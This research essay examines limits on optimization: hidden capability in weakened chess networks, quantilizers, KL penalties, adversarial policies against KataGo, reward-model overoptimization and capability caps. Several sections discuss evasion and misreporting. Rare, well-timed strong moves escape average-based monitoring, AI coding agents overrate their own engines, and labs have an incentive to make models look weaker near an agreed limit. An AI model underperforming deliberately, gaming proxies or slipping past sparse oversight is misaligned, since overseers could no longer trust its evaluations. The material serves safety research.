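An AI agent that fails a task may never have learned how to do it, or may have the capability and not be using it. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the failure for safety, because an unused capability may return when someone changes the setting, the instructions or a small part of the network, while an absent one requires new training. Maia-2's rating setting lowers its performance but does little to limit its capability, at least for tactics that depend on the current board. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend that people testing an AI system's capabilities vary the instructions and the role they give it, and check whether limited interventions improve its performance.

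With enough data, a developer can teach a network almost anything, so an intervention that recovers a skill must be small to count as evidence that the network already had it. Karvonen's method does well by this standard because it adds fixed numbers to the model's state and never trains the model on a correct move. Retraining the output layer gives weaker evidence because it uses hundreds or thousands of positions labeled with the right answer.

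Leaving strong games out of the training data may not keep a capability out of a network. Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained only on weaker players' games also had unused strength, which appeared at a low temperature. The experiment measured only the models' play and did not examine their internal states.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* provides the closest evidence about internal states. It examined networks trained to imitate people at different skill levels and found that many concepts were easier to read in the networks that imitated stronger players. This suggests that a network trained on weak players' games may lack knowledge that a stronger network set to play badly still has but doesn't use. But how easily concepts can be read from a network is an unreliable guide to its strength. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through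 the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

Nobody appears to have tried the output-layer test on a network trained only on weak games. It might do quite well, because weak players notice many attacks on their pieces, and a network trained to predict their moves would probably learn to represent attacks. If new output layers raised its accuracy to around 80%, the Maia-2 result would mean only that a low setting preserves basic facts that any chess network learns. If its accuracy stayed far lower, Maia-2's low-setting states would probably contain something learned from strong players. Omitting strong players' games from the training data would then limit a network in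 a way that lowering its rating setting does not.

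## Engines built for a style or for a weaker partner

Programmers can also change which kinds of moves an engine prefers without trying to make it weaker or more human. In older engines, they adjust the evaluation by hand. In newer ones, a network learns a style from a particular player's games. Some researchers have also built strong engines that adapt to a weaker partner.

### Contempt and personality settings

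Changing the feature weights in an engine's handcrafted evaluation changes its style of play. Pawel Koziol, who wrote the engine Rodent, made a personality named after the defensive world champion Tigran Petrosian. Koziol explains in *Rodent online personality creator* that this personality plays defensively and is more willing to give up a rook for a knight or bishop. His Larsen personality puts less weight on attack and defense, so other positional features matter more.

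Another setting, *contempt*, makes an engine avoid draws. Costalba (2012), in *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*, added a simple version to Stockfish that scores a draw by repetition below zero. In an example from Mediocre Chess' *Contempt factor*, a guide for engine programmers, a draw counts as −50 centipawns. If the engine is slightly worse and can either repeat moves for a draw or play on in a position it scores at −30, it plays on because −30 is the higher score.

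| Contempt | Score for the draw | Score for playing on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 | Draw |
| 50 | −50 | −30 | Play on |

The engine gives up 30 centipawns by its own evaluation to keep the game going. It would never give up more than 50, because beyond that the draw becomes the better option.

Stockfish later used a broader version of contempt that adds a bonus to one side's evaluation, which discourages that side from simplifying the position. Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, set the default to 20 centipawns, the highest value that passed tests for lost strength, after 25 failed. Against Stockfish 7, which was about 130 Elo points weaker, contempt improved the engine's results, by about 30 points at 40 centipawns.

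A small stylistic preference barely weakens an engine, because many positions have several nearly equal moves. Stronger preferences can weaken it much more. According to the notes for contributors to Rodent IV, creating a personality sometimes lowers the engine's strength by hundreds of Elo points. Costalba (2014), in *Dev Builds » 20140601-1137*, removed Stockfish's adjustable evaluation weights because users could do little with them except weaken the engine.

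Contempt also stopped working when Stockfish moved to neural evaluation. After several failed attempts to adapt the option, Nicolet (2021) removed it in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*. In Leela, the user instead enters the rating difference between the players, and the engine adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw and loss. Lc0 (2023) suggests a difference of 250 for games in which Leela starts without a knight. According to the same announcement, entering the ratings of ordinary players doesn't weaken the search, which still finds tactics those players would miss.

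These settings therefore influence which good move an engine plays without limiting how hard it optimizes. Similarly, suppose the designer of the maximizer in the earlier heating example added a \$5 bonus for adjustments that are easy to reverse. The bonus could change the maximizer's choice between adjustments that save \$28 and \$30. But switching off the frost protection saves \$70 more than any ordinary adjustment, so the maximizer would still do it.

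### Models of a single player

Maia imitates the average player of a given rating. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a personal version for each of 400 Lichess players by continuing Maia's training on that player's games. On average, the personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the Maia network nearest each player's rating. The gain depended heavily on how many games the player had played.

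| Games by the player | Accuracy of the nearest Maia | Accuracy of the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the network memorized details that didn't carry over to new games.

The personal models can also identify an unknown player. The researchers ran all 400 models on a set of games and picked the player whose model predicted the most moves. With 100 games, this method picked the right player 98% of the time. A small advantage in accuracy is enough because it adds up over many moves. If 100 games supply 3,000 moves, a model with 55% accuracy predicts 1,650 correctly and one with 50% predicts 1,500, while chance typically shifts each count by only about 27.

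Much of the evidence comes from openings, which people repeat. With 10 games, the method identified 86% of players from all their moves but only 11% from moves after the first 30 half-moves. With 100 games, it identified 55% from those later moves, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. Players' mistakes were as distinctive as their other moves. The method was right 98.9% of the time when it used only moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that such models could expose people who want to remain anonymous, or let someone practice against a copy of a future opponent.

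Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played the 5,000 games previously needed to imitate an individual player. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced this requirement to about 20 games with a system called Maia4All. They trained Maia-2 on frequent players from every rating band, giving each player a separate vector instead of one for their band. For a new player, a second network finds the frequent players with the most similar moves and averages their vectors. The system then adjusts this average to fit the new player's games, leaving the rest of Maia-2 unchanged.

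With 20 games from each new player, Maia4All predicted their moves with 53.2% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2 and 51.9% for fine-tuning Maia-2's rating vector directly. With 500 games, Maia4All's accuracy rose to 53.7%. From about 20 games, the matching network could also pick the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy, although these were frequent players it had already learned to recognize.

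A designer who wants a base distribution could use this approach to imitate one careful operator, including their mistakes, from a short record, instead of averaging over many operators.

Famous players are harder to copy. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) gave Maia-2 a separate vector for each of 16 leading players of the past, but this raised its average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Matilda's style vectors also help less with stronger players.

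The researchers also tried judging style without requiring exact move matches. They reduced each move, along with the positions before and after it, to a point on a map, then compared the distribution of the player's points with the model's. On their scale, 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Separate sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average, and the personal models differed from their players by 0.141. Adding a search reduced the models' difference to 0.101, even though their move-matching accuracy fell to 26.3%.

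Sogliuzzo and colleagues treat this as an initial result because the search may simply have spread the moves out more evenly. The measure also wouldn't detect a copy that sacrifices pieces as often as an expert but in the wrong positions.

### Combining grandmasters

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) combined models of several grandmasters into one engine. They fine-tuned ten copies of Karvonen's chess language model, each on the games of one grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura, and then joined the five strongest copies. At many points inside the combined network, a small component called a *router* selects two of the five and blends their outputs, so the mixture can change from move to move.

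On average, each copy predicted 48.3% of its own grandmaster's moves. The other nine copies predicted 46.6% of those moves, and the original model predicted 46.3%. The copies therefore learned something specific to each one, but most of their predictions would suit any of the ten players.

The original model scored 54.1% against Stockfish at level 0. The separate copies scored between 57.8% and 65.6%, and the combined engine scored about 69%. The combined engine also beat control versions whose five parts were trained on random selections of the same grandmasters' games, so dividing the data by player seems to have helped.

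Style accounts for only part of the strength gain. A model lost immediately if it made an illegal move, and the separate copies made one in roughly 13–22% of their games. Preventing illegal moves raised the five strongest copies' scores by 11 to 15 percentage points. The engine is also far weaker than the people it imitates. Their games had an average rating of 2817, while Karvonen rates Stockfish's level 0 at about 1300.

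### Simulating a mood

A person's play can also change during a game. *Ailed* (Resendez Prado, 2026) simulates this with a mood score that ranges from −100 for stress to +100 for overconfidence. After every move, the program updates the score using material, king safety, mobility, control of the center and the number of pieces under attack. It then adjusts the move probabilities from a model of human play by dropping very unlikely moves, flattening or sharpening the remaining probabilities, reweighting the moves by rank, and capping the probability of any one move.

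The flattening and sharpening step works like temperature. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Maximum stress flattens these to 47%, 33% and 19%, while maximum overconfidence sharpens them to 78%, 20% and 2%.

Resendez Prado ran 12,414 games against a version of Maia-2 that imitates 1100-rated players and always plays its most likely move. The table shows the results when Ailed also used Maia-2's probabilities, with 667 games for each starting mood.

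| Starting mood | Score with mood effects | Draws with mood effects | Score without mood effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed (−80) | 30.1% | 155 | 36.4% |
| Neutral (0) | 44.4% | 402 | 38.5% |
| Overconfident (+80) | 50.8% | 596 | 37.0% |

The overconfident games averaged only 16 half-moves, and 89% were draws. At this setting Ailed mostly plays Maia-2's first choice, so it was nearly playing against itself, which would explain a score close to 50%. It also took few risks, which is odd for simulated overconfidence. With a much weaker model supplying the probabilities, the score stayed between 9.2% and 9.9% whatever the starting mood.

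The mood setting therefore behaves more like a strength control that varies during the game than like a playing style. It may still make a more interesting opponent, but Resendez Prado didn't test whether people find it humanlike.

### Playing alongside a weaker partner

A strong engine's best move may require a precise follow-up that a weaker player won't find. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this problem using two kinds of team chess, with a strong engine and Maia 1100 on each team.

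In *tag team*, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it, and they can't consult each other. In *hand and brain*, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses a move with a piece of that type. The standard strong engine was a version of Leela that the researchers estimate at about 3050 Elo. They built three alternatives:

- The *tree* engine runs a search using Maia's own policy and value function.
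- The *expector* uses models of the other players to work out the average result of each choice. In tag team, it considers every outcome of the next two coin tosses.
- The *attuned* engine is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

An invented example shows how the expector chooses in hand and brain. If it names the queen, the best queen move gives a 90% chance of winning, but Maia finds it only 30% of the time and otherwise plays a move that gives 40%. The average chance of winning is 55%. If it names a rook, 80% of the time Maia plays a move that gives a 70% chance, and otherwise it plays one that gives 60%, for an average of 68%. The expector therefore names the rook, although the strongest move is with the queen.

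The first two columns of results show how each engine's team scored against Leela's team. The last column shows how each engine scored against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Engine partnered with Maia 1100 | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
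| A second Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines were much weaker than Leela but better partners for Maia. A second copy of Maia was a terrible partner, so working well with a weaker player is a separate skill from playing weakly. The expector picks whichever option has the highest expected chance of winning, so it isn't a mild optimizer. Its advantage comes from predicting more accurately what will happen when someone else makes the next move.

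In tag team, the expector's own moves lowered its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lost an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Part of this gap came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version of the expector that only tried to exploit the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57.0%. An agent that can predict people's mistakes could likewise use that knowledge to help or exploit them.

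The skill also depends on having an accurate model of the partner. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with models of 23 individual players while it still planned for a generic Maia of similar rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23. With a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100 as its partner, the expector scored 44%, and 55% after the researchers gave it a model of that partner. They didn't test any of the engines with human partners.

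## Why limits that work in a game can fail for a general agent

Most of the limits in these engines apply to one move at a time, but a game lasts for dozens of moves. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer has to make 40 moves. If it draws one whole plan from the best 10% of human plans, its expected harm is at most 10 times the human average. If it quantilizes each move separately, each move can become 10 times as likely as in human play, so a sequence of 40 can become $10^{40}$ times as likely.

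A bound that loose restricts almost nothing. In Jacob and colleagues' chess experiments, Maia typically assigned a probability of about 24% to the move a 1900-rated player chose. At that rate, a particular series of 40 ordinary moves has a probability of about $10^{-25}$, even with the opponent's replies fixed, and the bound would let the agent play that series every time.

### Limiting each step or the whole plan

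How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. The table shows how far a 0.1-quantilizer can raise expected harm above the human level over 40 decisions.

| Kind of harm | One choice of a whole plan | A separate choice at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Small losses that add up over independent cases | 10 times | 10 times |
| A disaster that needs three particular steps | 10 times | 1,000 times |
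| A disaster that needs all 40 steps | 10 times | $10^{40}$ times |

For the middle row, suppose an operator can cause a disaster only by taking three unusual steps in a row, and takes each with a probability of 1%. The operator then causes the disaster once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step could cause it once in 1,000 attempts, and an agent that quantilizes whole plans at most once in 100,000.

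Taylor analyzed the case in the first row, a series of independent games whose utilities and costs add up. Making each choice separately is safe there, but not when one decision changes the next situation, because the agent may then reach situations in which even ordinary human actions do a lot of damage.

Choosing whole plans avoids this problem but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan's proxy score is the sum of 40 independent, normally distributed scores, each with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing every step with $q = 0.1$ raises the total by about 70 points. Quantilizing the whole plan raises it by only 11, because good and bad steps tend to cancel out, so even the best 10% of plans are close to average. This helps explain why, as MIRI acknowledges, ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. To gain 70 points from a single choice, the agent would need a $q$ of about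 $2 \times 10^{-28}$, and the resulting bound, though much better than $10^{40}$, would still be useless.

It would also need an impractical number of draws. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that quantilizing a language model's outputs adds only a few bits of optimization while using a lot of compute, and suggests that a larger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive.

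Because the opponent will reply, a plan for a game also has to specify a response to every position that might arise, not just a list of moves. The agent has to estimate how well those responses will work before it starts. A chess program can make this estimate by simulating games, but an agent working in a company would need a good simulation of the company.

In a small environment with a known list of states, a designer can instead limit how much more often the agent reaches each state than a reference policy does. The best policy under this limit can be computed in polynomial time, so finding it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The limit's guarantee covers harms that depend on the state and add up over time. This approach is difficult to apply to a general agent because its states are hard to list.

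### What one or two strong moves are worth

An agent that behaves like a weak player on nearly every move may still be unsafe, because a few exceptions can add strength. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much they add by studying cheating in which a player secretly uses an engine for only a few moves to avoid detection.

Both players were versions of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500. A third version, set to 3190, watched the game and could choose a limited number of White's moves. Keren tried three ways of timing this help:

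- *Random* timing picks the moves by chance.
- The *threshold* rule compares the expected result after the helper's move with the average after several simulated moves by the weak player. The helper steps in if the difference is large enough.
- The *waiting* rule also estimates how much the helper could gain by saving its move for later. It steps in only if acting now looks at least about as good.

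Each score in the table is White's average over a million games.

| Moves supplied | Random timing | Threshold rule | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – |
| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

Two well-timed moves from the helper raise White's advantage from about 10 Elo points to about 266, while five randomly timed moves raise it to only 60. Most of the value therefore comes from knowing when to step in, and the helper had to analyze the position on every turn to know that. Keren limited how often the helper acted without limiting this analysis.

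The effect would probably be smaller between people. Players rated about 1500 on Lichess win less reliably from good positions than the weakened Stockfish does, and Keren estimates that this would lower the scores by about 0.08. One well-timed move would then give a score of about 0.63, still a substantial advantage.

These results count against any limit on an agent's *average* departure from human behavior. Suppose the weak player would have found each of the two moves a quarter of the time anyway. Always playing them adds 2 bits of KL divergence for each move, so together they average only 0.1 bits per move over a 40-move game. Someone inspecting a random sample of moves would probably see nothing unusual. The results are more encouraging for a human supervisor who can overrule an agent only occasionally, provided the supervisor can recognize the decisions that matter.

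### Errors that an opponent can find

Keren's scores, like those from nearly all engine experiments, measure playing strength. They can't show that a limit prevents harm, because the rules of the game define winning exactly and winning more games isn't harmful.

Go is a partial exception. KataGo's goal is exact, but its network only estimates who is winning, and this proxy has errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained a second program, the adversary, to find these errors. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit but couldn't see its weights.

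Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the rule blocked only that one known error, and a new adversary trained against the patched version found the attack on circular groups, which exploits a different one.

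Training the new adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

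KataGo's developer, replying to the forum post *Beyond the Board*, explains that circular groups are rare when the program plays itself. They also come in a huge number of variations, depending on details such as the size of the loop and whether the group inside it can survive. The network gets too few examples to learn every variation, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough.

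Rare patterns can cause similar errors without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black survives by letting White capture several stones and then capturing White's stones in return. At one point in the solution, an AlphaZero-type network gave White a value of 0.99, close to certain success. The researchers suspect that such patterns were too rare in the network's training data.

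KataGo's developers began adding circular positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks and two other defenses. The researchers trained or retrained each adversary in the table against a defended network.

| Defense | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
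|---|---|---|
| Circular positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defense, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defense, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, with a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The other defense used a different network design, a vision transformer. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, this network played at a nearly superhuman level but remained vulnerable to the original attack. The defenses made attacks require more computation, especially when KataGo searched a lot. But the adversary that won 81% of its games still needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent.

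More search helped KataGo because a deep enough search reaches the position where the group is captured, and the rules of Go then correct the network's mistake. Search can't correct an agent's proxy in this way if the proxy leaves out what people care about. Looking further ahead then only helps the agent find more states that score highly for the wrong reasons, much as the adversary looked for positions that KataGo misjudged.

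None of these defenses kept KataGo close to human play. Amateurs beat the adversary, so an anchor policy that accurately imitated them might help. But a network trained on human games would also see very few circular groups, so it might fail to predict the simple defense that people would find.

### Over-optimized language models

Language models offer more direct evidence about flawed proxies. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

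A large reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, measured with natural logarithms. The improvement in the true score closely followed

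$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The best-of-n formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. KL divergence grows slowly with $n$, so the score also declines slowly as $n$ increases. If the true score peaked when choosing the best of 19 answers, the improvement would disappear when choosing the best of about 8,100. Larger reward models and more training data improved the true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

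Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The penalty kept the model from moving as far, but at any given KL divergence the true score was no higher than without it, so the penalty in effect just stopped training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a fixed KL limit doesn't restrict every method equally.

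Some newer methods train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization in these methods follows the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

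Whether a KL penalty can work depends partly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

In an invented example, a language model's answers receive $t$ or more undeserved points with probability $1/t^2$, a heavy-tailed distribution. Training raises that probability to $10/t$, which adds at least 10 points to the average score. The last column gives the penalty for the same change when the original probability is $e^{-t}$, a light-tailed distribution.

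| Undeserved points, $t$ | Original chance, heavy tail | New chance | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.86 bits | 14.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.12 bits | 14.3 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 bits | 14.4 bits |

When the proxy is heavy-tailed, the model can earn those points with almost no KL divergence by very rarely giving an extremely overrated answer. The rest of its answers stay the same, so it is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists in this case. They call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization gains nothing, though an overrated answer could also be harmful.

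A quantilizer's cap is much stricter here. In the last row, training makes the overrated answer 10 million times as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer could make it at most 10 times as likely, which would raise its probability from one in a trillion to one in 100 billion.

But quantilizing doesn't avoid the loss of usefulness. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among outputs whose proxy scores exceed a threshold. They assume that the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to that of the base model, because almost every output above the threshold scores highly due to error. A quantilizer with a very small $q$ would have the same problem.

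If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. For example, if true value and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true value on average. True scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment eventually fell, so the errors there must have been of some other kind.

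Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would greatly overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required about 19 bits while raising the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. So these models probably didn't have the problem, although the researchers expect future ones might. They also think independence fails in practice, so their favorable theorem may not apply even when the tails are light.

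Michael Cohen and colleagues made a different argument in 2024, about base models that learn to imitate people. Such a model has no examples from situations that have never occurred, so if it is cautious, it will give some probability there to many kinds of behavior, including some that the people it imitates would never choose. An agent can create an unfamiliar situation and then behave badly in it with little KL divergence from the base model.

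For example, suppose the base model gives a one-in-1,000 chance that a person in such a situation would pursue the score regardless of the consequences. An agent that acts this way diverges from the base model by about 10 bits in total. Its first few actions are evidence that the person behaves this way, so the base model then assigns a high probability to similar actions, and continuing adds almost nothing to the total.

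The argument assumes that the base model updates its predictions like an ideal Bayesian reasoner and that the agent can plan its way into unprecedented situations. Cohen and colleagues thought the systems of the time were too weak to show exactly this failure. As a theoretical remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when plausible models of the person make different predictions.

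### Partial remedies

Kwa and colleagues' simplest remedy is to cap the reward for each output, so that a rare answer can't be worth a million points. Chess and Go already have this protection, because no result is better than a win. The piKL experiments, in which a KL penalty made engines both stronger and more human, therefore did not test the heavy-tailed case. The cap has to apply to individual rewards. If a developer caps only the benefit from the *average* reward, a policy can still reach a high average through rare, enormous errors.

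Another remedy is to limit how often the agent reaches each state instead of how often it takes each action, since a few ordinary-looking actions can lead somewhere people never go. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend this. Kwa and colleagues cite their work but note that a KL penalty on states has the same weakness when errors are heavy-tailed.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing through SITAlign, a method that picks answers by maximizing one goal while requiring acceptable scores on others, such as harmlessness. The paper reports supporting results on several benchmarks and proves limits on how far the method can fall short of the best solution. The method is useful when developers can measure the harm they want to avoid, but it still maximizes its main goal and has no effect on harms that none of the scores detects.

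Remedies for best-of-n have limits too. Adding randomness to the choice helped only modestly in the robot experiments described earlier. To choose the right $n$, a developer has to measure the true score on at least a sample of cases.

### What changes outside the board

A chess program can list every legal move, so a designer knows exactly what each limit applies to, but a general agent has no such list. A designer could count writing a message as one action, 200 words or 1,000 keystrokes, and each choice gives a different bound. With $q = 0.1$, quantilizing each of 200 words can make a message up to $10^{200}$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, while quantilizing the message as a whole can make it at most 10 times as likely.

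The amount of human data matters too. Each of the original Maia networks learned from 12 million games. If an action never occurs in that many independent records, its true frequency is probably below one in 4 million, and a 0.01-quantilizer would take it at most once in 40,000 decisions. If there are only 1,000 records, its true frequency could still be 0.3%, and the same quantilizer could take it 30% of the time.

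Engine programmers also get quick, clear results. Keren could run a million games to get a single score, and Jacob and colleagues could try several penalties and see which one best matched human moves. Someone setting a limit for an agent that manages investments or a power grid might wait years to see a rare failure, and might lose their job over the experiment.

Finally, a game engine can only make moves. Stockfish at level 0 can't raise its own level, and KaTrain's bots can't make KataGo search deeper. But an agent with access to a computer might change its settings or run a stronger program. Keren's experiment suggests that if a limited agent can consult an unlimited one, even one or two well-timed consultations may undo much of the limit.

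### Where engine methods could still help

The case for these methods is strongest when a task resembles games in most of these respects. For example, a company might handle millions of small refund requests. For each request, an agent could draw ten complete decisions from a model of experienced staff and use the one that scores highest on a proxy. The payment system could block any refund above $200, whatever the agent decides.

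Each decision is a whole plan, and most requests have little effect on one another, so harm adds up instead of multiplying. If staff wrongly pay out an average of 50 cents per request, and the model predicts their decisions accurately, the agent's wrong payouts average at most $5 per request. The company would also have many examples of human decisions and could check a sample of the agent's decisions within days.

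Such an agent might be useful without departing far from human behavior, since a modest search made Maia 1900 much stronger without making it less humanlike. If office work is similar, an agent could gain a good deal from checking the consequences of actions that competent people already consider. It is much less likely to gain this way on tasks that people can't do at all.

Even the refund agent would face something like the Go adversary. Customers could try thousands of wordings until they found one the model got wrong, then share it with others. The requests would no longer be independent, and the model's predictions about staff would be least reliable for those wordings. The $200 cap would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the predictions being right.

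## Elo settings and proposals to cap AI capability

A Stockfish user can set the chess engine's target Elo rating to 1500 or 2500, for example. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a somewhat similar limit for general AI. Laboratories would agree on a measure of their models' capability and stop at a chosen value until they had better safeguards. Chess has had such a measure for decades, but an engine's Elo setting still corresponds only loosely to its playing strength.

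### One setting, two ratings

Two papers from 2026 give different ratings for Stockfish at Skill Level 5. Frisoni and colleagues used Stockfish's official ratings, which put that level near 2,204. Acher and Jézéquel, in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, measured about 1,658 on their own hardware. Against an opponent rated 1,658, the engine would score about 96% at the first rating and 50% at the second.

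Time and hardware can produce such a gap. Level 5 chooses its move after searching to depth 6, which takes a modern computer a fraction of a second. A longer game or a faster machine therefore hardly helps it, but does help opponents that search at full effort, so its rating can fall even though the setting hasn't changed. Frisoni and colleagues limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move instead of a fixed time, so that its play wouldn't depend on the computer. This makes a match easier to repeat, but the official ratings were measured under other conditions.

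Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. Stockfish's developers fitted their rating formula to games against versions of a single engine, Stash, and the resulting ratings may not hold against people. The formula puts Skill Level 7 at about 2,500, while rough estimates for Lichess put the same level, with the search limited to depth 5, at 1,500. The depth limit explains some of that difference, and the change from engine to human opponents probably explains some of the rest.

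Developers who rate their own systems can introduce another error. Acher and Jézéquel had AI coding agents build chess engines in 17 programming languages, and the agents rated their own engines 200 to 1,100 points too high. They played too few games, at time controls too short for a reliable search. With ten games and no draws, chance alone typically shifts an estimate by about 110 points up or down. But the agents also used these estimates to decide whether a change had helped, which would tend to favor lucky results. An AI company approaching an agreed limit would instead have an incentive to make its model look weaker than it is.

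### Perplexity as a yardstick

General AI has no single game to win. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that an Elo rating for a math test would give the chance that one system outscores another, but not how much better it is at math.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To test the result, they give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability $p_i$ it gave to each token that actually came next. Its *log-perplexity* over $N$ tokens is

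$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and its *perplexity* is $e^{\ell}$. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures. The last column converts each one to a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

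| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the test text was computer code. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what capabilities will come next, so a limit on this scale is unlike a chess rating, which at least predicts results against known opponents. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

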